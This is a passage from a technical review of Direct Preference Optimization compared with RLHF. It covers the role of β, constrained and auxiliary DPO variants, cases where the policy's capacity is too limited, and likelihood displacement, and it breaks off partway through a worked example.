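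The population loss shows where DPO ends. With Bradley–Terry labels, a share p = σ(Δr) of people choose y_w and the rest choose y_l. Writing u for β(δ of π − δ_ref), the average loss on the pair is

−p log σ(u) − (1 − p) log σ(−u).

The derivative of the loss with respect to u is σ(u) − p, which is zero only at u = Δr. This gives δ = δ_ref + Δr/β, the RLHF optimum, whatever the sign of δ*. At β = 0.5, the policy that gives the better answer 28% of the time has a loss of 0.582, while an even split has a loss of 0.602. DPO training that started from an even split, with the same reference policy in the loss, would therefore make the better answer less likely.

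The error is in the half of the proof that deals with a violated condition. Yang and colleagues take the RLHF optimum, shift a little probability from y_l to y_w, and show that the DPO loss falls. But their calculation counts only the labels where y_w won. People choose y_l in a fraction 1 − p of the comparisons, and the shift raises the loss on those labels. The net change in loss is the KL divergence between the true choice probabilities and the shifted policy's predictions, which is never negative, so the shift cannot lower the population loss.

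This step of the proof doesn't use the violated condition. It would also show that DPO differs from RLHF when the reference policy favours the better answer, yet the other half of the proof concludes that the two methods agree in that case. The first half relies on Bradley–Terry labels, and the second treats each observed winner as certain.

Yang and colleagues make this second reading explicit in an appendix. They accept that substituting the policy for the reward is valid whatever the sign of δ*, but they place DPO's optimum at an infinite margin. That is correct for one-sided labels, but it then holds at every β and with every reference policy, for two-stage RLHF as well as DPO. Their condition therefore does not separate the good cases from the bad ones. They compare DPO trained on one-sided labels with RLHF given the true reward, not with two-stage RLHF trained on the same data.

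They also say that RLHF favours y_l when the condition fails, and call this the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence. In their view, the remaining difference is that developers can diagnose the problem in RLHF and adjust β, whereas the DPO loss does not reveal it. The DPO loss can indeed fall while δ stays negative, but DPO already computes the log-probabilities of both answers at every step, so a developer can use them to record δ. Lowering β also changes the DPO optimum exactly as it changes the RLHF one.

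They also argue that DPO gets stuck during training in an undesirable region, where δ lies between δ_ref and zero, because the weight on a pair shrinks as δ rises towards zero. In the example at β = 0.5, the weight starts at 0.5 and is still 0.19 when δ reaches zero, so progress slows but doesn't stop. With δ_ref = −47 and β = 0.1, the weight at zero would be 0.009, and δ might well never reach zero in a training run of ordinary length. However, whenever the condition fails, the RLHF optimum is also in this region, so a policy that stops there has not necessarily departed from RLHF.

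The inequality is still a useful test of whether the KL-regularised optimum orders a pair correctly, and it applies equally to DPO and RLHF.

### How often the condition fails

For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at β = 0.1, Yang and colleagues find that 45.5% of the preference pairs violate the condition. The reference margins have a standard deviation of 46.7, while the average Δr/β is only 0.20, so the condition is almost equivalent to δ_ref being positive.

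The 45.5% violation rate is hard to interpret because the reward term is so small. At β = 0.1, an average Δr/β of 0.20 means an average reward gap of 0.02. Under Bradley–Terry, people would choose the preferred answer only 50.5% of the time with that gap, so the reward scores are probably not on the log-odds scale that the formula requires. If the reference margins are roughly normally distributed, a reward gap of 1 on every pair would lower the violation rate to about 37%.

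Much of the spread in margins probably comes from differences in length. Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1. If the average token lowers the log-probability by one nat, an answer 50 tokens longer has a log-probability about 50 nats lower. A long, helpful answer can therefore easily fail the condition against a short, poor one.

With margins this large, no single β works well for all pairs. If the reward gap is 1, β would have to be below 0.021 to reverse a margin of −47. At that value, the same reward gap would make the preferred answer e^47 times as likely as the rejected one on a pair whose answers are equally likely under the reference policy.

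### Constrained Preference Optimization

Yang and colleagues' own method, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), adds a reward for positive margins to the RLHF objective, namely γ times the average of δ over the preference pairs. This objective has no simple closed-form optimum. They approximate its optimum by replacing some of the trained policy's probabilities with those of the reference policy, which gives the loss

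−log σ(β(δ of π − δ_ref) − γ(1/π_ref(y_w) + 1/π_ref(y_l))).

With γ = 0, this is DPO. With Bradley–Terry labels, a positive γ raises the optimal margin by the extra term divided by β. In the example at β = 0.5, γ = 0.022 is enough for an even split between the two answers, and with γ = 0.25 the policy gives the better answer over 99.9% of the time.

They prove that a large enough γ makes the optimal margin positive on every pair. The proof assumes that DPO's optimal margin equals δ_ref + Δr/β whatever the sign of that sum, which contradicts their earlier theorem. With one-sided labels, the CPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, as the DPO loss does, so CPO doesn't fix the problem that theorem depends on.

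The extra term is also rather blunt. It stays the same if the two reference probabilities are swapped, so a pair that the reference policy already orders correctly gets as large a push as one that it orders wrongly. For whole answers, the term is enormous. A 100-token answer at one nat per token has a probability of about 10⁻⁴³, so with γ = 0.25, the value in the main experiments, the term would be around 10⁴³. Every pair would keep its full weight, and the loss would push all the margins up without limit. The experiments presumably use a much smaller quantity, such as an average probability per token.

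A second version, E-CPOC, requires δ to be at least γ on every pair. It has no access to the reward gaps, so it is designed for the worst case, a gap near zero. On a pair that the reference policy orders wrongly, the sharpest form of the constraint gives an optimal margin of γ + Δr/β, which no longer depends on δ_ref. In the example with γ = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the better answer gets a probability of 89%, although 52% would satisfy the constraint. Yang and colleagues leave testing this version to later work.

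Llama 3 was trained with CPO on preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of instructions and answers. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.6%, compared with 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, CPO's win rate was 32.6% and DPO's was 28.9%, and the 90% confidence intervals don't overlap.

To test the reference policy's role more directly, they fine-tuned the model on the rejected answers from part of the data. They then used this model as the reference and trained on the remaining pairs with the labels unchanged.

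| Share of data used to worsen the reference | Pairs violating the condition | DPO, length-controlled win rate | CPO, length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

CPO clearly produces better answers than DPO from these reference policies. The results don't show how much DPO lost, because its earlier score of 25.1% came from an older judge model than the one used in this test. CPO also lost between 6 and 10 points, compared with the 34.0% it scored from the ordinary reference policy under the newer judge.

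Another comparison counts against their explanation of the gain. They changed every negative δ_ref in the DPO loss to zero, which makes the optimal margin positive on every pair under Bradley–Terry labels, as their theory requires. But this model's length-controlled win rate was only 23.9%, ten points below CPO's. So a positive optimal margin on every pair is not enough to produce CPO's advantage, which seems to come from the particular sizes of its margins.

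### β also changes the size of a training step

In DPO, β sets the target margins on the compared pairs and affects how fast training moves towards them. It does not itself limit how far the policy moves, because the DPO loss has no separate KL penalty.

Let m be the change in a pair's margin since the start of training, δ of π − δ_ref. The derivative of the DPO loss −log σ(βm) with respect to m is

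−β σ(−βm).

At the start m is zero, so the derivative is −β/2. Halving β therefore doubles the distance to the target, Δr/β, and halves the size of the first step. If plain gradient descent acts directly on m, the implicit reward gap βm grows at a rate proportional to β². Training then takes a hundred times as many steps to reach the same gap when β is ten times smaller.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, tested this by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset. The runs used stochastic gradient descent, which moves the parameters in proportion to the gradient, with a fixed learning rate. Across a twentyfold range of β, the ratio of the initial gradient to β stayed constant to within about 2%. The final KL divergence was 0.54 nats per token at β = 0.01 and 0.83 at β = 0.002, but at still smaller values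 of β the policy stayed close to the reference.

Kruzhilov explains the peak by assuming that training on a pair effectively stops once the size of the derivative drops to some small number, t. Setting β σ(−βm) equal to t and solving for m gives

m = log(β/t − 1)/β, for β > 2t.

If β is below 2t, the first step is too small for training to move the policy. Above this threshold, m rises to a peak near β = 4.6t and then falls. Fitting the sweep gives t ≈ 0.0006, so the threshold is about 0.0012 and the peak is at about 0.0028. The formula applies to one-sided labels, because it depends on how early training stops. With Bradley–Terry labels and enough training, m would settle at Δr/β.

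The usual settings of β lie well above this peak, so raising β should still keep the policy closer to the reference. Most developers also use adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale the gradient and largely cancel a constant factor in it. With AdamW, Kruzhilov found the same loss of movement only at very small β.

The loss values are also hard to compare between runs. A margin change of 10 at β = 0.1 and one of 100 at β = 0.01 give the same DPO loss of 0.313, although the second policy has moved ten times as far in log-probability. Kruzhilov found runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL divergences differed several-fold. Dividing the DPO loss by β removes the leading factor of β from the gradient without changing the optimum, and Kruzhilov proposes a loss rescaled in a similar way. The developer can then choose the learning rate separately from β.

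### Moving too far from the reference

A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference policy, but that isn't always an improvement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this problem in RLHF using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's choices, optimised answers for the second model's score and tracked the gold score. Optimising too hard for the second model's imperfect score can make the gold score fall, which is known as over-optimisation.

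In the 2024 summarization experiments with DPO, IPO and a third loss, called SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues fitted a formula from this earlier work to their win rates. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the formula is

quality = d(a − b log d),

where a and b are constants. Quality rises until d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls after that. This curve halved the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well. The results therefore support a rise followed by a fall, but not this formula in particular. Each win rate also came from only 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points near 50%, so small differences between neighbouring values of β mean little.

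In these runs, β was clearly related to the final KL divergence but didn't fully determine it. With the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the reference than the larger models and began to get worse almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model kept more of its quality as the KL divergence grew. Rafailov and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in quality when they tested DPO and SLiC with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on dialogue data.

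Raising β didn't remove every unwanted effect. The implicit reward depended more on an answer's length when the KL divergence was small, and in the smaller models. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model relies more on simple features when it has limited capacity or is kept close to the reference policy. A length penalty changed the relation between win rate and KL divergence but didn't prevent over-optimisation.

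Rafailov and colleagues also suggest why a small β is risky, treating the model's choice of each token as a separate decision. The value of a partly written answer is then β times the logarithm of the average of exp(score/β) over its possible continuations, weighted by the reference policy. As β falls, this value approaches the highest score. Suppose there are 100 equally likely continuations with a true score of 0, and the model wrongly scores one of them at 1. The error raises the value by 0.02 at β = 1 and by 0.54 at β = 0.1. A mistake about one continuation that nobody compared can therefore change the model's earlier choices. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

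### The best β depends on the data

In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on two versions of the same dialogue data. The first version used the original pairs, in which the two answers are often similar in quality. The second kept each preferred answer but replaced the rejected one with an answer from a fine-tuned model, which usually widened the gap in quality. On the original pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33%. On the altered pairs, a higher β generally helped.

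Wu and colleagues attribute this to the size of the quality gap and conclude that easy pairs lead to overfitting at low β. The way they built the second dataset suggests a related explanation. Nobody compared the answers in the new pairs. The human-preferred answer was always labelled the winner, so the labels are completely one-sided, and a larger β slows the resulting drift.

Unreliable labels can also favour a much larger β. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) describes runs where a model created the preference pairs by judging its own answers. At the standard β of 0.1, the trained model solved 5.1% of problems at the first attempt. The best configuration, with β = 5, solved 13.6%, which was still worse than supervised fine-tuning. When the labels contain little information, a larger β limits the harm mainly by keeping the policy from learning from them.

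Other recent sweeps found much smaller effects:

- *DiffCoT* (2026) reports accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems for two models, using a DPO loss within a larger training method. A β of 0.1 was best in all four combinations. Changing it to 0.05 or 0.2 cost between 0.8 and 3.0 percentage points, and 0.15 was at most half a point worse.
- *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found β = 0.2 best for recognising paraphrases, with modest differences. In its pairs the correct label always beats the incorrect one, so these preferences are unanimous too.
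- *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) tried values from 0.05 to 0.5 on a 7-billion-parameter model that handles both text and images. The effects on image generation were within the noise, and those on answering questions about images were also small.
- *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025) compared 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 on nursing notes. The average perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 14.2, 14.0 and 14.1. Only the middle value was a statistically significant improvement on supervised fine-tuning, but this doesn't establish that it beats the other two.

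*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a model's abilities can change abruptly at particular values of β. It tested 13 values from 0.0005 to 0.1 on three 7-billion-parameter models. Each run lasted 200 steps with four pairs per step, and the tests of logic and arithmetic had three items each. In the Mistral sweep, the results next to the reported transition could change sign with the random seed. With so little training and so few test items, noise could produce such jumps.

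These studies suggest that a β between about 0.05 and 0.2 is a reasonable starting point when the labels are fairly reliable, and that tuning within that range makes only a small difference. But they use different tasks and optimisers, so a value that works well in one study may not suit another training run.

### Changing β from pair to pair

If the best β depends on the data, a developer might adjust it during training. Wu and colleagues first consider a separate value for each pair,

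β_i = β₀(1 + α(M_i − M₀)),

where M_i is the policy's implicit reward gap on the pair at a base temperature β₀, M₀ is a running average of these gaps, and α between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the adjustment. They found this unstable, so their method uses the average gap in each batch in place of M_i. A batch that the policy already orders by a wide margin gets a larger β, and one with small gaps gets a smaller β.

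A second part of the method filters out unusual pairs. It scores each pair by the height of a normal distribution centred on M₀. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) describes it as sampling the pairs in each batch according to these scores. This is meant to remove mislabelled pairs and pairs too easy to teach the model anything. Wu and colleagues report improvements of more than 10% over DPO for models of several sizes.

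The filter can't distinguish labelling errors from honest disagreement. Suppose a pair has a true reward gap of 1, the policy has learned this gap exactly, and M₀ and the standard deviation are both 1. The 73% of labels that favour the better answer lie at the centre of the distribution. The other 27% have a gap of −1, two standard deviations below the centre, and score 14% as high. If the filter keeps labels in proportion to their scores, 95% of the remaining labels favour the better answer. Training then pushes the policy towards a reward gap of 3 instead of 1. This helps if the minority labels are mistakes, but otherwise it moves the policy away from the RLHF optimum.

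*SP^2DPO* (2026) instead sets β for each pair before training, based on an analysis of the pair's meaning, so that a serious safety violation and a minor style issue can have different values. It describes a larger β as producing stronger updates, whereas Wu and colleagues describe it as more cautious. Each description fits part of the training process, because a larger β makes the first steps larger but makes the final margin smaller if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and training runs to completion.

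A separate β for each pair also breaks the link to RLHF, which has one β for the whole objective. Suppose A has a reward 1 above B, and B has a reward 1 above C. If β is 0.1 for the neighbouring pairs and 0.2 for A and C, the target change in margin is 10 for all three pairs. No policy can meet all three targets, because if A's margin over B and B's margin over C each rise by 10, A's margin over C rises by 20. The result then depends on how often each pair occurs in the data, as it does for cyclic preferences, even though a single reward explains every label.

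## A model that cannot represent the RLHF optimum

A neural network may be unable to meet all of DPO's targets at once, because the probabilities of its answers depend on shared parameters. This can happen even when β is the same for every pair and all the labels come from a single reward. Gopalan and colleagues give a very small example in which, because of this limitation, DPO leaves the model worse than it was before training.

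### One parameter for three answers

A prompt has three possible answers, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The trained policy has only one parameter, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to

(e^θ, e^(−θ), 1).

At θ = 0, the model equals the reference policy. Raising θ makes answer 1 more likely and answer 2 less likely, and lowering θ does the reverse. No value of θ makes both answers more likely than answer 3, although both have higher rewards. A tabular policy can make both more likely, and its RLHF optimum at β = 2 is (0.31, 0.51, 0.19).

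The derivation's other assumptions all hold. People's choices follow Bradley–Terry, the number of labels is unlimited and the reference policy covers every answer well.

The implicit rewards of the three answers are βθ, −βθ and 0, up to a shared constant. Suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between answers 1 and 3. The true reward gap for this pair is 1, so DPO sets βθ ≈ 1, or θ ≈ 1/β. That fits the pair but lowers the probability of answer 2, the best one. At β = 2, the probability of answer 2 falls from 33% to 19% and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.88. The implicit rewards then imply that answer 1 beats answer 2 in 88% of comparisons, but people choose it in only 27%.

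If the three pairs are equally common, the DPO loss is lowest at βθ ≈ −0.43. The policy then moves in the opposite direction, and the average reward rises to 2.08. RLHF with the true reward also lowers θ, regardless of how often each pair appears.

| | θ, β = 2 | Answer 2, β = 2 | Average reward, β = 2 | Answer 2, β = 0.1 | Average reward, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 33% | 2.00 | 33% | 2.00 |
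| DPO, almost only 1–3 pairs | 0.50 | 19% | 1.88 | 0% | 2.00 |
| DPO, ten times as many 1–3 pairs | 0.20 | 27% | 1.94 | 0% | 1.98 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.21 | 41% | 2.08 | 99% | 2.97 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.33 | 45% | 2.13 | 100% | 3.00 |
| Tabular optimum | – | 51% | 2.32 | 100% | 3.00 |

At β = 0.1, which is closer to normal practice, the mix of pairs determines whether the policy almost always gives answer 1 or almost always gives answer 2. If the 1–2 and 2–3 pairs are equally common, the policy switches from one to the other when 1–3 pairs become about 3.6 times as common as either. This threshold is the same at every β because the loss depends on β and θ only through their product.

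### DPO as a weighted projection

The example illustrates a general theorem. Let n(y, y') be the number of times the data compares y with y', and let p(y, y') be the true share of people who prefer y. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, among all the implicit rewards r that the policy can express, DPO selects the one that minimises

sum over pairs of n(y, y') × D(p(y, y') ‖ σ(r(y) − r(y'))).

Here D is the KL divergence between two coin flips, one with the true probability of heads and one with the predicted probability. The result follows because the expected DPO loss on a pair equals D plus the entropy of the labels, which doesn't depend on the policy.

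DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards the policy can express, meaning that it finds the nearest point in that set. Rewards for three answers form a plane, since adding a constant to all of them makes no difference. A tabular policy can express every point in the plane, so the distance is zero and it doesn't matter how heavily each pair counts. The one-parameter policy can express only a line, and the true reward lies off it, so the nearest point depends on those weights. Uneven counts have the same effect on cyclic preferences, but the cause in that case is that no reward fits the labels, rather than that the policy cannot express the right one.

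RLHF with the true reward doesn't use the pair counts at all. When β is large and the policy stays close to the reference, its optimum is approximately

θ = covariance of r and g / (β × variance of g),

where g = (1, −1, 0) is the rate at which each answer's log-probability changes with θ. The covariance and variance are those under the reference policy, −1/3 and 2/3, so θ ≈ −1/(2β). With many parameters, the same calculation gives what is known as a natural gradient step, the change that gains the most reward for a given KL divergence.

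DPO takes nearly the same step when developers sample both answers in each pair from the reference policy and the reward gaps are small enough for the logistic function to be almost linear. DPO then minimises the squared error in the reward gaps, weighting each pair by π_ref(y)π_ref(y'), and setting the derivative to zero gives the formula above. With equal counts in the example, DPO reaches −0.43/β instead of −0.5/β because the logistic function flattens noticeably at a gap of 2.

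Sampling from a uniform reference policy would produce equal counts, so the example applies only when the harmful mix of pairs comes from another source. That source could be another model's answers, which developers often reuse, or a deliberate choice of pairs. Real datasets also tend to have only one or a few pairs per prompt, so the counts for any single prompt are very uneven. Shared parameters may average this out over many prompts, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

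RLHF with the true reward cannot end with a lower average reward than the reference policy, because the reference policy is always available and has no KL penalty. This guarantee holds only if the reward model can express the true reward. A reward model restricted to the same line would learn the same implicit reward as DPO, and by the theorem of Swamy and colleagues the two methods would produce the same bad policy.

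### Why good coverage does not prevent the failure

Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not enough for DPO to reach the optimal policy. In their example, no policy can give any answer more than three times as often as the reference policy, so C_glo is at most 3. Yet Song and colleagues prove that DPO's regret is at most a constant times C_glo √ε, which seems to imply a good policy.

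The two results are consistent because ε is the squared error of the learned reward. When almost all the pairs compare answers 1 and 3, the learned rewards are 1, −1 and 0, and the true ones, shifted by a constant, are 1, 2 and 0. After the best constant shift, the mean squared error is still 2, whereas predicting the same reward for every answer would give an error of 0.67. The bound remains true, but it allows a large regret because more labels can't reduce ε.

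Good coverage prevents a small reward error from becoming a large policy error, but it doesn't make the reward error small. In Song and colleagues' construction, a small reward error leads to a large policy error because coverage is poor. Gopalan and colleagues object that DPO might never produce the implicit reward used in that construction. Gopalan and colleagues' example avoids this objection because the bad policy is the exact minimum of the DPO loss, so any successful optimiser would find it.

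### AuxDPO

Their repair, AuxDPO, gives each answer in the data an extra trainable number, a(y), which helps to explain the labels but has no direct effect on the policy's probabilities. The loss on a pair becomes

−log σ(implicit reward gap + a(y_w) − a(y_l)).

Without a restriction, these offsets could fit all the labels and leave the policy untrained. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that would not affect RLHF near the reference policy. In the one-parameter example, the offsets for answers 1 and 2 must be equal. Near θ = 0, any probability that answer 1 gains comes from answer 2, so raising both rewards by the same amount does not affect how RLHF updates θ.

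Adding offsets of 1.5, 1.5 and 0 to the implicit rewards solves the problem. At the approximate RLHF optimum, θ = −1/(2β), the implicit rewards are −0.5, 0.5 and 0, and adding the offsets gives 1, 2 and 0. The gaps between these are exactly right for all three pairs, so training now leads to this θ regardless of the pair counts.

Gopalan and colleagues tested this with 50 comparisons of answers 1 and 3 and five of every other pair. Their figures match a β of 1. DPO lowered the average reward from 2 to 1.90 and IPO lowered it to 1.97, while AuxDPO raised it to 2.20. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO reached 2.17, IPO 2.03 and AuxDPO again 2.20. The exact RLHF optimum at β = 1 has θ close to −1 and an average reward of 2.42, so AuxDPO achieves only about half of the possible improvement. This doesn't contradict their theorem that AuxDPO approaches the RLHF optimum when β is large.

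For language models, they replace the exact restriction with a penalty on

‖average of a(y) ∇log π_ref(y) over the answers in the data‖²,

where ∇log π_ref(y) is the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters. They then fine-tuned three models and tested whether each gave the better of two answers a higher probability. One test set was RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preference pairs. The other came from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, with a correct and an incorrect answer in each pair. They trained either on 80% of the benchmark itself or on UltraFeedback. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the starting model.

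| Model | Benchmark | DPO, trained on benchmark | AuxDPO, trained on benchmark | DPO, trained on UltraFeedback | AuxDPO, trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | MMLU-Pro | 57.1 | 63.3 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | RewardBench 2 | 56.0 | 66.7 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | MMLU-Pro | 39.6 | 45.8 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | RewardBench 2 | 77.2 | 86.4 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
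| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | MMLU-Pro | 53.1 | 61.8 | 11.3 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | RewardBench 2 | 55.1 | 65.3 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons, usually by more when the training data came from a different source than the test data. IPO beat AuxDPO in one of them, when the smaller Llama model was trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MMLU-Pro. The gain was 14.6% with IPO and 12.5% with AuxDPO.

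A more direct test scored the larger Llama model's generated answers to MMLU-Pro questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training. After training on UltraFeedback, it was 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. DPO lowered accuracy in some subjects. In history, for example, accuracy fell from 38.1% to 32.6% with DPO but rose to 47.4% with AuxDPO.

These improvements are large, but the theory probably doesn't explain them. The restriction on the offsets has one equation for each trainable parameter and one unknown for each answer. The 8-billion-parameter model has far more parameters than UltraFeedback has answers (about 256,000), so the gradients of those answers are normally linearly independent. Then only all-zero offsets satisfy the restriction exactly, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. The practical version prevents this by enforcing the restriction only through a soft penalty and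 keeping the offsets away from zero.

Another explanation is that the offsets act as regularisation. The correct answer always wins in the MMLU-Pro pairs, so DPO's margins have no finite target. An offset can account for part of a one-sided label and so reduce the pressure on the policy to widen its margin. The experiments don't separate this effect from the one in the theory, and they don't compare AuxDPO with two-stage RLHF, which it is supposed to approximate. AuxDPO also used more memory with the 8-billion-parameter model, where most of the GPUs reserved 81 GiB each, compared with 26 GiB for DPO.

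### When the reward model is the weaker one

Shi and colleagues extend the comparison to cases where the reward model, the policy or both are too limited. They assume unlimited Bradley–Terry labels on answers sampled from the reference policy, and they score each final policy by the RLHF objective with the true reward.

| Reward model | Policy class | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can express the true reward | Contains the optimum | DPO and RLHF are equally good |
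| Can express the true reward | Too limited | RLHF is at least as good as DPO |
| Too limited | Contains the optimum | DPO is at least as good as RLHF |
| Too limited | Too limited, but expresses the same rewards | DPO and RLHF are equally good |
| Too limited | Too limited, and expresses different rewards | Either can win |

The second row uses effectively the same one-parameter policy as Gopalan and colleagues, but with true rewards of 1, 1 and 0. DPO has to predict that answers 1 and 2 win equally often, which forces θ to be zero. It therefore leaves the uniform reference policy unchanged at every β, so the policy gives the zero-reward third answer a third of the time.

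Under RLHF with β = 0.1, the best policy in the class instead almost always gives one of the good answers (answer 1 or, equally well, answer 2) and scores 0.89, while DPO's policy scores 0.67. When β is above 1/3, the KL penalty outweighs the gain, and the uniform policy is the RLHF optimum too. This failure occurs only when β is fairly small, but unlike the previous one, it doesn't require an unusual mix of pairs.

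For the third row, Shi and colleagues put the same restriction on the reward model and use a tabular policy. This reward model must score answer 3 halfway between the other two. Answers 1 and 2 are equally good according to the labels, so the best fit gives all three answers the same score, and RLHF stays at the reference policy. DPO has no separate reward model, so the restriction does not affect it. At β = 0.1, DPO's policy divides its answers almost equally between 1 and 2 and scores 0.96, while RLHF again scores 0.67.

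When both models are too limited in different ways, either RLHF or DPO can score higher, depending on the example. In one example, the reward model can represent only a single reward function, which ranks answer 2 last even though answer 2 is one of the two best. RLHF with this reward still scores 0.73, ahead of DPO's 0.67, because it makes answer 3 somewhat less common. In another, DPO beats RLHF even though the reward model is more expressive, but the difference in score is only about 0.000005. These examples prove that no general ranking of the two methods exists, but they don't show which method usually does better.

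Shi and colleagues also find numerically that sampling new pairs from the policy during training can help DPO when the reward model and the policy are limited in the same way, but may not close the gap with RLHF when only the policy is limited.

### Simple rewards can require complicated policies

A policy needs to represent more than a reward model of the same size, because it has to choose each token before it has written the rest of the answer, while the reward model reads the finished answer.

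Suppose an answer has two tokens and earns a reward of 1 if the second is good and 0 otherwise, whatever the first token is. The reference policy follows a first token A with a good second token 50% of the time, and a first token B with a good one only 5% of the time. A reward model can ignore the first token. But at β = 0.5, the RLHF optimum must multiply the odds of A against B by

(0.5e² + 0.5) / (0.05e² + 0.95) ≈ 3.2.

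The optimal policy therefore depends on both the reward and what the reference policy tends to write next. Shi and colleagues use the general form of this argument to explain why a network of a given size is more likely to be too weak as a policy than as a reward model.

The same difference can also affect how many labels training needs. They study a two-token task in which each token has a list of d features, but only k of them affect the reward for the first token. The errors below are average squared errors in the reward gaps on the training pairs, for n comparisons and ignoring constants and minor factors:

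error of the reward model ≤ √(k log d / n),

error of DPO's implicit reward ≥ d/n.

Most features are irrelevant to the reward, and a reward model can use this. But DPO's parameters for the first token also have to capture which second tokens are likely to follow, and this can depend on all d features.

The bound gives RLHF an advantage only when labels are scarce. If d = 10,000 and k = 10, RLHF's expression is about 0.03 and DPO's is about 0.1 at 100,000 comparisons. The two are equal at about 1.1 million comparisons, and beyond that the theorem no longer shows that RLHF is better. The corresponding bounds on the quality of the final policy are (k log d / n)^(1/4) for RLHF and d/n for DPO, each times a factor that depends on the data. If those factors are equal, RLHF's proven advantage ends at about 48,000 comparisons.

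The result for the reward model also requires a training method that favours setting most feature weights to zero. Developers don't normally train reward models this way, so the theorem shows what is possible with a separate reward model, not what ordinary RLHF achieves. If the whole answer is a single choice and the reward is linear in its features, the reward model and the policy have the same parameters to learn, so the difference disappears.

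### Controlled experiments with GPT-2

To test these predictions, Shi and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model on a safety dataset. They used an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward and repeated each run with three random seeds. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layer and a linear output.

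The results matched the theory. With the true reward and a weakened policy, RLHF did better than DPO. With a weak reward model and a fully trainable policy, DPO did better. DPO also did better when both were weak, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the reward model being the weaker of the two. But these runs used an online version of DPO, so they don't directly test training on a fixed dataset.

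Another experiment compared ordinary DPO with reward modelling on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs. Both started from the same fine-tuned model, and all the trained models classified at least 85% of their training pairs correctly. As the data shrank, the separate reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward on labels for both overall quality and safety. This supports the claim about sample size, but the experiment measured reward learning, not the resulting policies.

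Shi and colleagues also cite the film-review experiment in the original DPO paper as a case where DPO beat PPO because the reward model was weak. That explanation is incomplete at best, since DPO also beat PPO when PPO used the true scores.

### How far language models are from a tabular policy

By parameter count, language models are far from tabular. A tabular policy would need about 10^470 numbers to cover the hundred-token answers to a single prompt, while an 8-billion-parameter model has about 10^10.

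DPO fails to match the RLHF optimum only if the network cannot express the particular reward behind people's choices, so the count alone doesn't determine how much harm the restriction does. That reward probably has a lot of structure. For example, two answers that differ by a synonym should usually have similar rewards, so a network doesn't need a free parameter for each.

A large network may also be almost tabular on its training data. If the gradients of the log-probabilities of the answers in UltraFeedback are linearly independent, a small change in the parameters can adjust each log-probability separately. The network can then fit all the pairs without the kind of conflict in the one-parameter example. But it can't separately control every answer outside the data, and the probabilities of those answers also change as it trains. With a finite dataset, it is therefore hard to distinguish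 limited capacity from poor coverage.

The conflict is more likely when developers train only a small part of the network, for instance with LoRA, which adds a few trainable parameters to a frozen model. Gopalan and colleagues varied the share of trainable layers from 25% to 100% and also tried training only the last layer or a small LoRA adapter. Accuracy generally rose with the number of trainable parameters, though the gains were smaller above 75%. AuxDPO's advantage over DPO was particularly clear in the two most restricted settings. These results are consistent with limited capacity hurting DPO, although it would hurt most methods.

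*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, finds that the choice between DPO and two-stage RLHF depends on how expressive the models are, how much data is available and which assumptions fail. Nobody has measured how far the reward behind real preferences is from the rewards a large language model can express. The theory gives the clearest guarantees at large β, where the policy stays close to the reference policy. At the usual values between 0.01 and 0.1, the policy has to change its log-probabilities much more to express the same reward gaps, so a network that can represent the optimum at β = 2 may fail to represent it at β = 0.05.

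## Training that lowers the probability of the preferred answer

DPO training can make the preferred answer less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The loss allows it because it depends only on the margin between the two answers in a pair. If both answers lose probability but the dispreferred one loses more, the margin grows, the loss falls, and the lost probability goes to answers outside the pair. The effect is commonly observed, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers for DPO's tendency to drive both probabilities towards zero.

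Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data compares only y_w and y_l. Both trained policies below make y_w ten times as likely as y_l, so they have the same DPO loss at β = 0.1.

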